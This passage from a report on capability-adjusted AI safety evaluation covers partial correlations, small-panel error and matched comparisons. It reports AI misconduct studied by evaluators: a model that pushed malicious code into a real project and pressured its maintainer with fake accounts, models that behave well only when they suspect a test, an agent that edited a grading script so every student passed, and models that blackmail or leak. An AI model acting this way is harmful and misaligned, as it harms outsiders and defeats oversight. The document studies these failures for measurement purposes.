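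The reply also has to allow for safety work so successful that it becomes standard. Ren and colleagues suggest judging new techniques partly by whether they make a safety property improve with scale. Suppose such a technique steepens the line from S = 50 + 3C to S = 50 + 8C, and every developer adopts it. A model with a capability score of 2 now scores 66 instead of 56. If an evaluator fits a new line to the latest models, this model's residual will be zero, and the 10 points the technique added will look like an ordinary benefit of capability.

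## How error and small panels distort adjusted results

Adjusting for capability can't correct for a capability score that poorly measures the relevant skill, a safety score that rewards the wrong behavior, or a panel (the set of models in the calculation) that is too small to separate a real pattern from chance. Wang and colleagues ran into all three problems in one study, and they report that one of their early findings disappeared when they tested more models.

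### Four benchmarks and a capability score

Wang's team wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What earns a high score | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
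| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions | Ignoring those instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks and tools to do them with | Completing little of the task | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office chat where an attacker has planted instructions | Ignoring those instructions | 5 |

Five models are too few to conclude anything about AgentDojo, so the main results concern the other three benchmarks. Only 18 models had usable scores on all three.

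The team calculated the capability score by averaging each model's standardized results on 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. They ran these tests themselves under the same conditions because developers' published figures come from different setups.

They also ran three outside tests to compare with the benchmarks. The first measured task success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second presented fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, and measured how often it did neither over 100 decisions. The third used 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates.

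### A scoring rule that rewards a constant answer

R-Judge's official score can reward a model that pays no attention to the records. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of records labeled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could somewhat distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702 because it missed many of the unsafe ones.

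Adjusting for capability would make this worse. Answering "unsafe" every time takes no skill, so a very weak model that did it would score far above the level expected for its capability, giving it a large positive residual.

The metric also affects how strongly R-Judge appears to depend on capability. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly clears, had a correlation of only +0.16. Wang and colleagues mostly use specificity when comparing R-Judge with other tests, but it has the opposite flaw to F1, because a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall, is 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe".

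### Partial correlation step by step

To find out whether two safety tests still agree after an adjustment for capability, an evaluator calculates residuals on each test and correlates them. This is a partial correlation. The version in this study uses ranks:

1. Rank the models on capability and on both tests. Tied models share the average of their positions.
2. Fit a line that predicts rank on the first test from capability rank, and subtract the predicted ranks from the actual ones.
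3. Do the same for the second test.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Here are five invented models, with 5 as the most capable or the safest:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | Rank on test Y | Expected rank on either test | Residual on X | Residual on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Beech | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
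| Holly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Oak | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Willow | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Each test has a rank correlation of 0.8 with capability. Without ties, this is also the slope of the line, so both tests have the same expected ranks. The tests correlate with each other at 0.7 before the adjustment and 0.3 after it, so much of their agreement came from capability.

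Some researchers use an ordinary Pearson correlation in the last step instead of ranking the residuals again. That version has a shortcut formula, which needs only the three correlations between test X, test Y and capability C:

partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

Here it gives (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17. The two versions usually differ less in larger panels. For AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, they gave +0.75 and +0.74 across the 18 models.

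### What remained after the adjustment

The first row of this table shows how capability correlated with the three outside tests. The other rows show partial correlations between the safety benchmarks and the same tests. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, no adjustment | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
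| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more customer-service tasks but tended to blackmail or leak more often. Large exceptions included o3-mini, which blackmailed or leaked in 1% of decisions, and Mistral Large, which did so in 85%. More capable models were about as resistant to jailbreaks as less capable ones. An evaluator who assumed that capability affects all safety tests the same way would therefore have overcorrected some scores and undercorrected others.

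The correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is the only adjusted result that clearly stands out. Wang and colleagues checked it by randomly shuffling one set of residuals 99,999 times, and about 5 shuffles in 10,000 gave a correlation as strong. The result also didn't depend on a single AI judge, since the correlation was still +0.67 when they replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini.

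But AgentHarm and the jailbreak test measure much the same thing, whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm presents the request as a task for an agent, and the jailbreak test presents it as a disguised question. Their agreement is evidence of convergent validity, and a developer could reasonably use either one to judge how readily a model complies. A good AgentHarm score does not show that a model is also unlikely to blackmail anyone, since the correlation between the two was only +0.13.

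Another possible explanation is that some models refuse almost everything. Wang's team compared AgentHarm scores with refusals of harmless requests that only sound dangerous and found almost no correlation (−0.01 across 17 models). This makes blanket refusal a less likely explanation, although 17 models are too few to rule it out.

Two models are missing from the result because they never produced a usable AgentHarm score. The team recalculated the correlation with every possible pair of scores for them, in steps of 0.01, and it stayed positive, between +0.46 and +0.78.

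### Why seven models were not enough

Early in their project, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off in results for seven models, but it disappeared when they had results for 18. In the smaller panel, models that were better at clearing safe records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. The trade-off would have been easy to explain, since a model that rates other agents' behavior as low-risk might also rate its own that way.

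Chance alone can produce a correlation as strong as the first one. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of their rank correlation across random panels is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. When Wang's team drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

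Researchers who compare many pairs of tests tend to notice the strongest correlation, which is the one most likely to be partly due to chance. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

The uncertainty came from having so few models, and more test questions would not have reduced it. Each model's score was already fairly precise. When the team randomly split each benchmark's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with reliabilities of 0.96 or higher after the usual correction for test length.

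A small panel can also hide real relationships. None of the adjusted correlations with task success was statistically significant, but a study with 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62 and only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. These results therefore don't prove that safety scores are unrelated to usefulness.

The link between capability and avoiding blackmail weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, but this case is less clear-cut than the supposed trade-off. The 95% intervals were −0.85 to +0.09 for the smaller panel and −0.54 to +0.22 for the larger one, so both include zero. The interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, also includes zero. Newer models may follow a different pattern, or the first estimate may have been unusually low by chance.

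The larger panel also included the original 21 models, so it was not an independent test of the first result. Before collecting the last batch, Wang and colleagues predicted in writing that the new correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation did fall in that range, but its interval included −0.44.

### Models from the same developer

Sample-size formulas usually assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence, but models from one developer often share training data, safety training and sometimes whole stages of development. All three Mistral models in the AgentHarm results were among the four least safe in the 18-model comparison, with scores of 0.35, 0.24 and 0.24. These scores probably reflect one company's approach more than three independent outcomes.

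A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose an evaluator estimates an average safety score from k developers with m models each. If D is the variance between developers and W is the variance among models from the same developer, the variance of the estimated average is

D/k + W/(k × m).

With five developers, four models each, and D and W both equal to 0.5, the variance of the mean is 0.1 + 0.025, or 0.125. Eight fully independent models with a total variance of 1 would give the same figure, so the 20 models are equivalent to only eight independent ones. Testing more models from the same five developers could never raise that number above ten, because the first term would stay at 0.1. Correlations become less certain in a similar way when both scores vary by developer.

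Resampling by developer takes this into account. For the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the 19 models came from eight developers. The procedure draws eight developers at random, with replacement, so some may count more than once and others may be left out. It keeps all the models of each developer drawn. The evaluator recalculates the partial correlation for each draw and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which here was +0.17 to +0.97. The adjusted correlation is therefore probably positive, but it could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

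Resampling developers instead of individual models can change a conclusion. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with the jailbreak test was 0.59 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail. Resampling individual models gave an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, which excludes zero, but resampling developers gave 0.00 to 1.10, which includes it. The two missing models also matter more when developers are resampled. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the interval for the main correlation would have run from −0.22 to +0.90.

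Eight developers is still a small sample, and OpenAI supplied six of the 19 models while three other companies supplied one each. Wang and colleagues therefore treat these intervals as descriptions of their panel rather than exact tests. Resampling also doesn't remove confounding when the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training.

Comparing models within each company avoids that problem but leaves only a few models in each group. In the larger panel, capability had a correlation of +0.71 with avoiding blackmail and leaks among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. The second figure is not decisive, because four models would fall into a perfectly reversed order by chance once in 24 times.

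The problem is worse when researchers study pairs of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that construct their text differently are less likely to give the same wrong answers. Their 38 models formed 703 pairs, but each model appeared in 37 of them. They estimated that differences between individual models accounted for 58.6% of the variance in the ranked diversity scores. By their variance formula, averaging the 703 pairs is then about as precise as averaging 32 independent pairs. They therefore resampled models and kept every pair that the drawn models formed.

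### When the capability score is imperfect

Even with a large panel, adjusting for a capability score that contains errors removes only part of the effect of capability, and the rest can look like agreement about safety.

Two safety tests that each correlate at 0.8 with true capability, and share nothing else, correlate at 0.64 with each other. If the evaluator measures capability perfectly, the shortcut formula gives

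(0.64 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.

Now suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance comes from true capability and the rest is random error. Its correlation with true capability is the square root of 0.7, or 0.837. Each safety test then correlates with the capability score at only 0.8 × 0.837 = 0.669, and the product of the two correlations is 0.448. The two tests themselves haven't changed, so their correlation is still 0.64. The partial correlation is

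(0.64 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) = 0.192/0.552 = 0.35.

More than half of the original correlation survives, though the tests share nothing except capability. The table shows the result for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |

If capability raised the score on one test and lowered it on the other, the same error would produce a partial correlation of −0.35. An evaluator might then report a nonexistent trade-off between two kinds of safety.

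Error in the capability score also distorts individual models' residuals, because it flattens the regression line. With a reliability of 0.7, a true line of S = 50 + 8C becomes S = 50 + 5.6C on average. A model with a true capability of 2 and a safety score of 66, exactly as the true line predicts, would on average appear 4.8 points safer than expected. Where safety scores rise with capability, noisy capability scores therefore make the most capable models look safer for their capability than they are.

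The capability measures in this study were highly reliable, with split-half reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. These figures describe how consistently the tests measure knowledge and reasoning on exam questions. An agent also has to choose tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. For a safety test that depends on those skills, the relevant figure is how well exam scores serve as a proxy for them.

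The capability score's correlation of +0.60 with success on the 40 customer-service tasks gives a rough estimate of how well it measures agentic skill. If its correlation with true agentic skill were also 0.6, its reliability as a measure of that skill would be 0.6², or 0.36. Two safety tests that each correlated at 0.8 with agentic skill would then have a partial correlation of 0.53 after adjustment for the score, even if they shared nothing else. The real partial correlation is probably lower. Each model attempted the tasks only once, and error in the results would weaken their correlation with the score, so the score's correlation with true skill is probably above 0.6.

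Using a test of agentic skill instead would introduce other errors. Wang and colleagues tried one that checks whether models can call software functions correctly and found that it rewarded strict adherence to the required syntax.

Format problems can also affect the safety scores. On InjecAgent, the share of usable outputs ranged from 39% to 100% and tended to be higher for more capable models. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 32% of attacks when the team counted only its usable outputs. Its score would have been 12% if every unusable output were counted as a successful attack, and 74% if every one were counted as a resisted attack.

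However, random error in the capability score can't explain the correlation of +0.72. Capability alone can't make two tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with capability. The jailbreak test's correlation with the capability score was only +0.08. Even if that score correlated at just 0.6 with actual capability, correcting for the error would raise the jailbreak test's correlation to only 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13. A skill that affects both tests but is unrelated to exam results could still explain the +0.72.

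### Straight lines, curves and ranks

Even with a perfect capability score, an evaluator must still choose what shape of relationship to remove. Suppose five models have capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each of two safety tests gives them scores of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, so capability completely determines the scores. The best-fitting straight line predicts −2, 2, 6, 10 and 14, which leaves residuals of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 on each test. Because the two sets of residuals are identical, the partial correlation is 1, even though the tests have nothing in common beyond capability. Converting everything to ranks solves the problem here because both tests rank the models in exactly the order of their capability.

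Tieman and Markou's correlated-failure study shows how much this choice can matter with real data. They measured how differently two models write by testing how well a file compressor shrinks their answers together, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. They then correlated this measure with how much more often than chance the two models gave the same wrong answer. A negative correlation means models that write more differently share fewer mistakes. The researchers controlled for the two models' average accuracy and the gap between them.

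| Capability control | Average correlation over ten benchmarks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 |
| Linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 |
| Quadratic | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Rank | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

With the linear control, the interval includes zero, so a reader could conclude that there is no relationship, but either of the other controls shows a modest one. After the linear control, squared and combined accuracy terms could still explain about 30% of the remaining variation in shared mistakes, so a lot of capability's effect was still in the data. On seven of the ten benchmarks, this remaining effect moved both measures in the same direction, which pushed the correlation toward zero.

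The choice of control variables mattered too. With ranks, controlling only for the gap in accuracy gave −0.053, about a third of the figure with both controls. Tieman and Markou prefer the rank version, and its agreement with the quadratic one is a good reason to trust it over the linear one here. But ranks discard the distances between models, so they can leave some confounding in place when capability affects the actual scores linearly. If an evaluator publishes only one version, readers can't tell whether another would have reversed the conclusion.

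### Recognizing a test

No choice of curve or control can adjust for an ability that the capability score doesn't include. The most troublesome such ability is recognizing safety tests. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will look safer as it gets better at spotting tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem when it investigated a July 2026 incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

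Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, first considered whether weak reasoning could explain that mistake. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models. The researchers concluded that a difference in general capability was not the cause. All of the clearly invalid arguments also favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue its task. Ordinary confusion should have produced errors in both directions.

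They then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often each would attack an outsider's software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among models Anthropic released later, the rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5. From these rates alone, Anthropic appeared to have almost solved the problem.

But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a test of whether they would stay within the limits set for them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the newer models may be better at recognizing the test or more inclined to look for one.

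An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two models never attack when they suspect a test and attack 30% of the time when they don't. The older model suspects a test in 2% of runs, so its attack rate is 0.98 × 30%, or 29.4%. The newer model suspects a test in 90% of runs, so its rate is 0.10 × 30%, or 3%. The measured rate falls by more than 26 percentage points, but in real use, with no test to suspect, the two would attack equally often. If the models had the same capability score, an evaluator would count the entire drop as a safety-specific gain.

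There is also some evidence that the newer Claude models really were more careful. When they held back from an attack, their stated reason was usually that it would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 more often gave up because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. However, this evidence consists of the models' own explanations, which the investigators could not check independently.

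A model that believes it is in a simulation, where nothing is real, may attack more freely than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A single measure of "test awareness" would combine this belief, which may raise the attack rate, with the suspicion of an alignment test, which may lower it.

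An evaluator could add a model's suspicion that it is being tested to the regression as a second control alongside capability, but suspicion is hard to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 2% of runs, but when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Adjusting for such an uncertain measure would leave much of the effect of suspicion in the results, just as adjusting for an unreliable capability score leaves much of the effect of capability.

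## Comparing models of equal capability

An evaluator can find two models that are about equally capable, such as the invented models Birch and Birch-S, and compare their safety scores without fitting a line or curve.

Two models are seldom exactly equal in capability, so the evaluator has to decide how large a gap to accept. This depends on how steeply safety scores change with capability. If safety scores rise by half a point for each point of capability, a 4-point gap in capability produces a 2-point difference in safety. That is tolerable when the models' safety scores differ by 20 points, but not when they differ by 3.

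Some comparisons hold much more fixed than others. This table runs from the strongest to the weakest:

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after a safety method | Developer, size and original training | Side effects of the method, including on capability |
| One family's models at different sizes | Developer and, roughly, the way of training | Capability, and any training steps that differ between sizes |
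| Different developers' models with similar capability scores | The capability score | Training data, safety training and any skills the score leaves out |

Comparing models of different sizes within a family reverses the usual design by keeping training roughly the same while capability varies. It shows how greater capability affects safety in one developer's models.

### One model before and after a safety method

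A before-and-after comparison is matched only if the safety method leaves capability unchanged, so the evaluator has to measure capability as well as safety. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SafeRI*, using Qwen3.5-9B, a model that accepts images and text and had already had some safety training. Their SafeRI method adds a small set of weights (a LoRA adapter) and a detector that uses the model's internal state before each token to estimate the risk of an unsafe continuation. When the estimate passes 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens, or longer if the risk persists. The rest of the time, the original model generates the answer.

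One comparison keeps the same adapter on all the time. Another uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, safety is the average of five benchmarks and general ability the average of three.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General ability | Change in safety | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.56 | 67.85 | | |
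| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | +2.85 | −7.41 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | +2.29 | −22.90 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | +2.32 | −0.21 |

The always-on adapter scores 0.53 points higher than SafeRI on safety, but it loses more than 7 points of general ability, while SafeRI loses almost none. SafeRI is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an assistant that is both safe and good at interpreting pictures, even though comparing safety scores alone would favor the always-on adapter.

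SafeRI is also the only one of the three that comes close to a matched comparison. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.59 for its general average and 0.12 for its safety average. The 0.21 drop in its general average is therefore within the normal variation between runs, while its safety gain of 2.32 is far outside it. For the other two versions, the safety gain combines the effects of the training and of making the model less competent.

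A frontier plot has general ability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here the frontier consists of the original, SafeRI and the always-on adapter. DPO is not on it because SafeRI beats it on both scores. The plot doesn't show which of the three is best, but it does show the trade-off between them. Moving from the original to SafeRI loses about 0.09 points of general ability per point of safety gained, while moving from SafeRI to the always-on adapter loses about 13.6.

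Ma and colleagues also applied three other published defenses to the same model. Two of them, DTR and IMMUNE, scored below the original model on both safety and general ability. A fourth defense, SafeWork-R1, is a separate 72-billion-parameter model that scored 90.11 on safety and 65.00 on general ability. Those scores would dominate the always-on adapter's, but Ma and colleagues treat SafeWork-R1 as an outside reference because it has a different base model and private training data. It should be included in the plot when a buyer is choosing between finished models, but not when a researcher is comparing methods.

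SafeRI's advantage is less clear on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, where it raised safety by only 0.78 points and DPO had the highest safety average, at 86.74. All four versions were on the frontier, since every increase in safety came with a loss of general ability.

Averages can also hide a trade-off between kinds of safety, as with the invented models Rowan and Spruce. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On Qwen3.5-9B, the always-on adapter lowered the XSTest score from 90.50 to 81.33, while SafeRI left it unchanged. On MSSBench, where the picture that comes with a request determines whether it is safe, the always-on adapter scored 66.12 and SafeRI scored 56.92. These two differences almost cancel out in the average.

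### Equal training settings do not give equal capability

Researchers often compare fine-tuning methods by running each with the same settings, such as the number of passes through the data. This doesn't make the resulting models equally capable, because models start at different levels and learn at different speeds. A safety method that restricts how the weights can change may also slow learning.

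Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue for tying such comparisons to a measured capability goal. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets with four combinations of settings each, for a total of 80 ordinary fine-tuning runs. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check, which let the researchers select the version of each model that was best at its task, as a company adapting a model would. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard, an AI judge, to label the responses.

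They also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it, and treats the difference as the direction of safety. Where the fine-tuning changes stray too far from that direction, SafeLoRA projects them back onto it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems:

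| Version | Correct answers | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate version | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.78% | 3.18% |

The safest SafeLoRA version learned very little mathematics, so it is useless to someone who fine-tuned the model for that purpose. The most accurate SafeLoRA version scores within a point of ordinary fine-tuning and gives less than half as many harmful responses. These two models are nearly matched in capability, so the comparison favors SafeLoRA.

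The same comparison favors ordinary fine-tuning over SafeLoRA for Qwen3-8B on science questions. The most accurate SafeLoRA version was 1.8 points less accurate and gave more harmful responses, 9.74% against 5.71%. The length of training also matters, because harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and less common after that. A study that stopped every model after one pass could therefore report damage to safety that a fully trained model would not have.

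A capability goal can still fail if it covers the wrong skill. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. Fine-tuning on ARC raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on it from 78.15% to 86.89%. But models fine-tuned this way also tended to answer the safety questions with a single character, and Llama Guard labeled many of those answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. Because a single letter doesn't help someone plan a crime, Llama Guard was misclassifying a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

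Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity as well. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model. High perplexity is a warning that the responses may be incoherent and their safety labels meaningless.

### One family at different sizes

In results from 2025 and 2026, larger models are sometimes safer and sometimes less safe than smaller models in the same family, so capability does not appear to affect safety in a consistent way.

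*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents under pressure to meet a performance target will break rules to do so. In one of the 40 scenarios, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, but the agent can edit their records. Each scenario has one set of instructions that demands the result and another that only makes it desirable. Up to four AI judges rate the agent's conduct from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as misconduct.

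OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b misbehaved in 28.8% of runs and the larger gpt-oss-120b in 36.2%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models showed the opposite pattern, with 43.8% for the version with 27 billion parameters and 28.8% for the much larger Max-Preview. Because each pair of models faced the same 80 situations, it is possible to count how many outcomes changed:

| Family | Larger model worse | Larger model better | Same outcome |
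|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 10 | 4 | 66 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 13 | 66 |

If size made no difference, each changed outcome would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that the larger Qwen model behaves better is strong, but the evidence that the larger gpt-oss model behaves worse is weak. The evidence in both cases is slightly weaker than these figures imply, because the two versions of a scenario are not independent.

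Individual runs suggest why greater capability can make an agent's behavior either worse or better. In a school scenario, the agent needed at least 85% of students to pass. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script and accepted the true result of 71%. The larger one read the script, found it could change the pass mark, and tried other values until every student passed. In a hospital scenario, the agent had to keep the cost of tests down for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever. The smaller Qwen model ordered only cheap laboratory tests. The larger one recognized a possible surgical emergency, included a CT scan, and accepted a bad cost rating.

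Even within a family, training may differ between model sizes. Li and colleagues assume it does not, but Max-Preview is proprietary and Alibaba could have given it extra safety training. Comparing generations controls for even less, since developers change their data and methods between releases. Among nine families, misconduct increased in four newer models and decreased in five. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero only for Grok, which rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, which rose from 6.3% to 21.2%.

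Advice to vulnerable people shows a similar lack of pattern. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages for *HearsayBench* from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions. One is from a student who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so telling her to apply for an emergency visa wouldn't help. An AI judge scores the replies from 1 to 5 on several measures. One of these, called Capability, measures whether the user could act on the advice, which is much narrower than general capability.

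| Change of model | Gain in usable advice | Gain in safety of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

The GPT models made the largest gain in safety, but it was mostly in avoiding physical harm, which improved by 0.75. Avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer, improved by only 0.23.

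*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 32 open models resist attacks and found no consistent relationship between size and safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families and among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Post-training can affect safety even when size is identical. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next have the same base model but differed considerably in safety.

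The larger Qwen models thus did better under pressure to meet a target and worse under attack. The two studies used different generations of Qwen, so either the models or the tests could explain the difference. Either way, a regression line fitted across all families could give misleading residuals for a particular family.

### Different developers' models at similar scores

Two models from the fine-tuning study illustrate how fragile a match between developers can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were less than two points apart on ARC. Their rates of harmful responses were 27.01% and 5.11%, so an evaluator who had matched them on ARC would conclude that the Qwen model was far less safe at equal capability. On the other three tasks, however, the two models were not equal at all:

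| Task | Qwen3-4B before | Llama-3.1-8B before | Gap | Qwen3-4B after | Llama-3.1-8B after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 78.15% | 76.35% | 1.80 | 86.89% | 85.60% | 1.29 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 87.19% | 72.00% | 15.19 | 90.06% | 90.81% | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 57.70% | 45.94% | 11.76 | 72.78% | 68.46% | 4.32 |
| Science questions | 29.47% | 48.07% | 18.60 | 75.27% | 74.07% | 1.20 |

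The gaps nearly closed after the models were fine-tuned on each task. Much of the original difference evidently came from how well each model's earlier training had prepared it for that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes this as a general problem that can make one model family look better than another even if no developer trained on the test questions themselves.

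Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. When they did this for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, older and newer models showed the same relationship between scale and accuracy.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the procedure is:

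1. Fine-tune every model on the benchmark's own training set, for five passes at each of three learning rates.
2. Keep the version of each model that does best on separate validation questions.
3. Test these versions on the benchmark and rank them.

Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the preparation to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single principal component also accounted for 86% of the variance in the prepared models' scores, which makes it more reasonable to match models on one capability number.

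The method requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, varied by over 16% depending on which dataset they used to prepare the model. They propose reinforcement learning instead. They first train the model on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each response that matches the majority answer among the model's 32 attempts.

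Models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning outscored their common base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost vanished. On MATH500, a small Llama base model originally scored 0.6% and a fine-tuned version of it scored 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. An evaluator relying on the original scores would not have matched these two models. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after preparation, however, so some differences were real.

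Preparation is slow and can go wrong. In one test, preparation with reinforcement learning took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, and with conventional fine-tuning it took 32 times as long. When Wang and Heckel left out the first step on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time guarantees a majority. Majority voting also works poorly for tasks such as writing code. Finally, evaluators must be able to train the models, which rules out many commercial ones.

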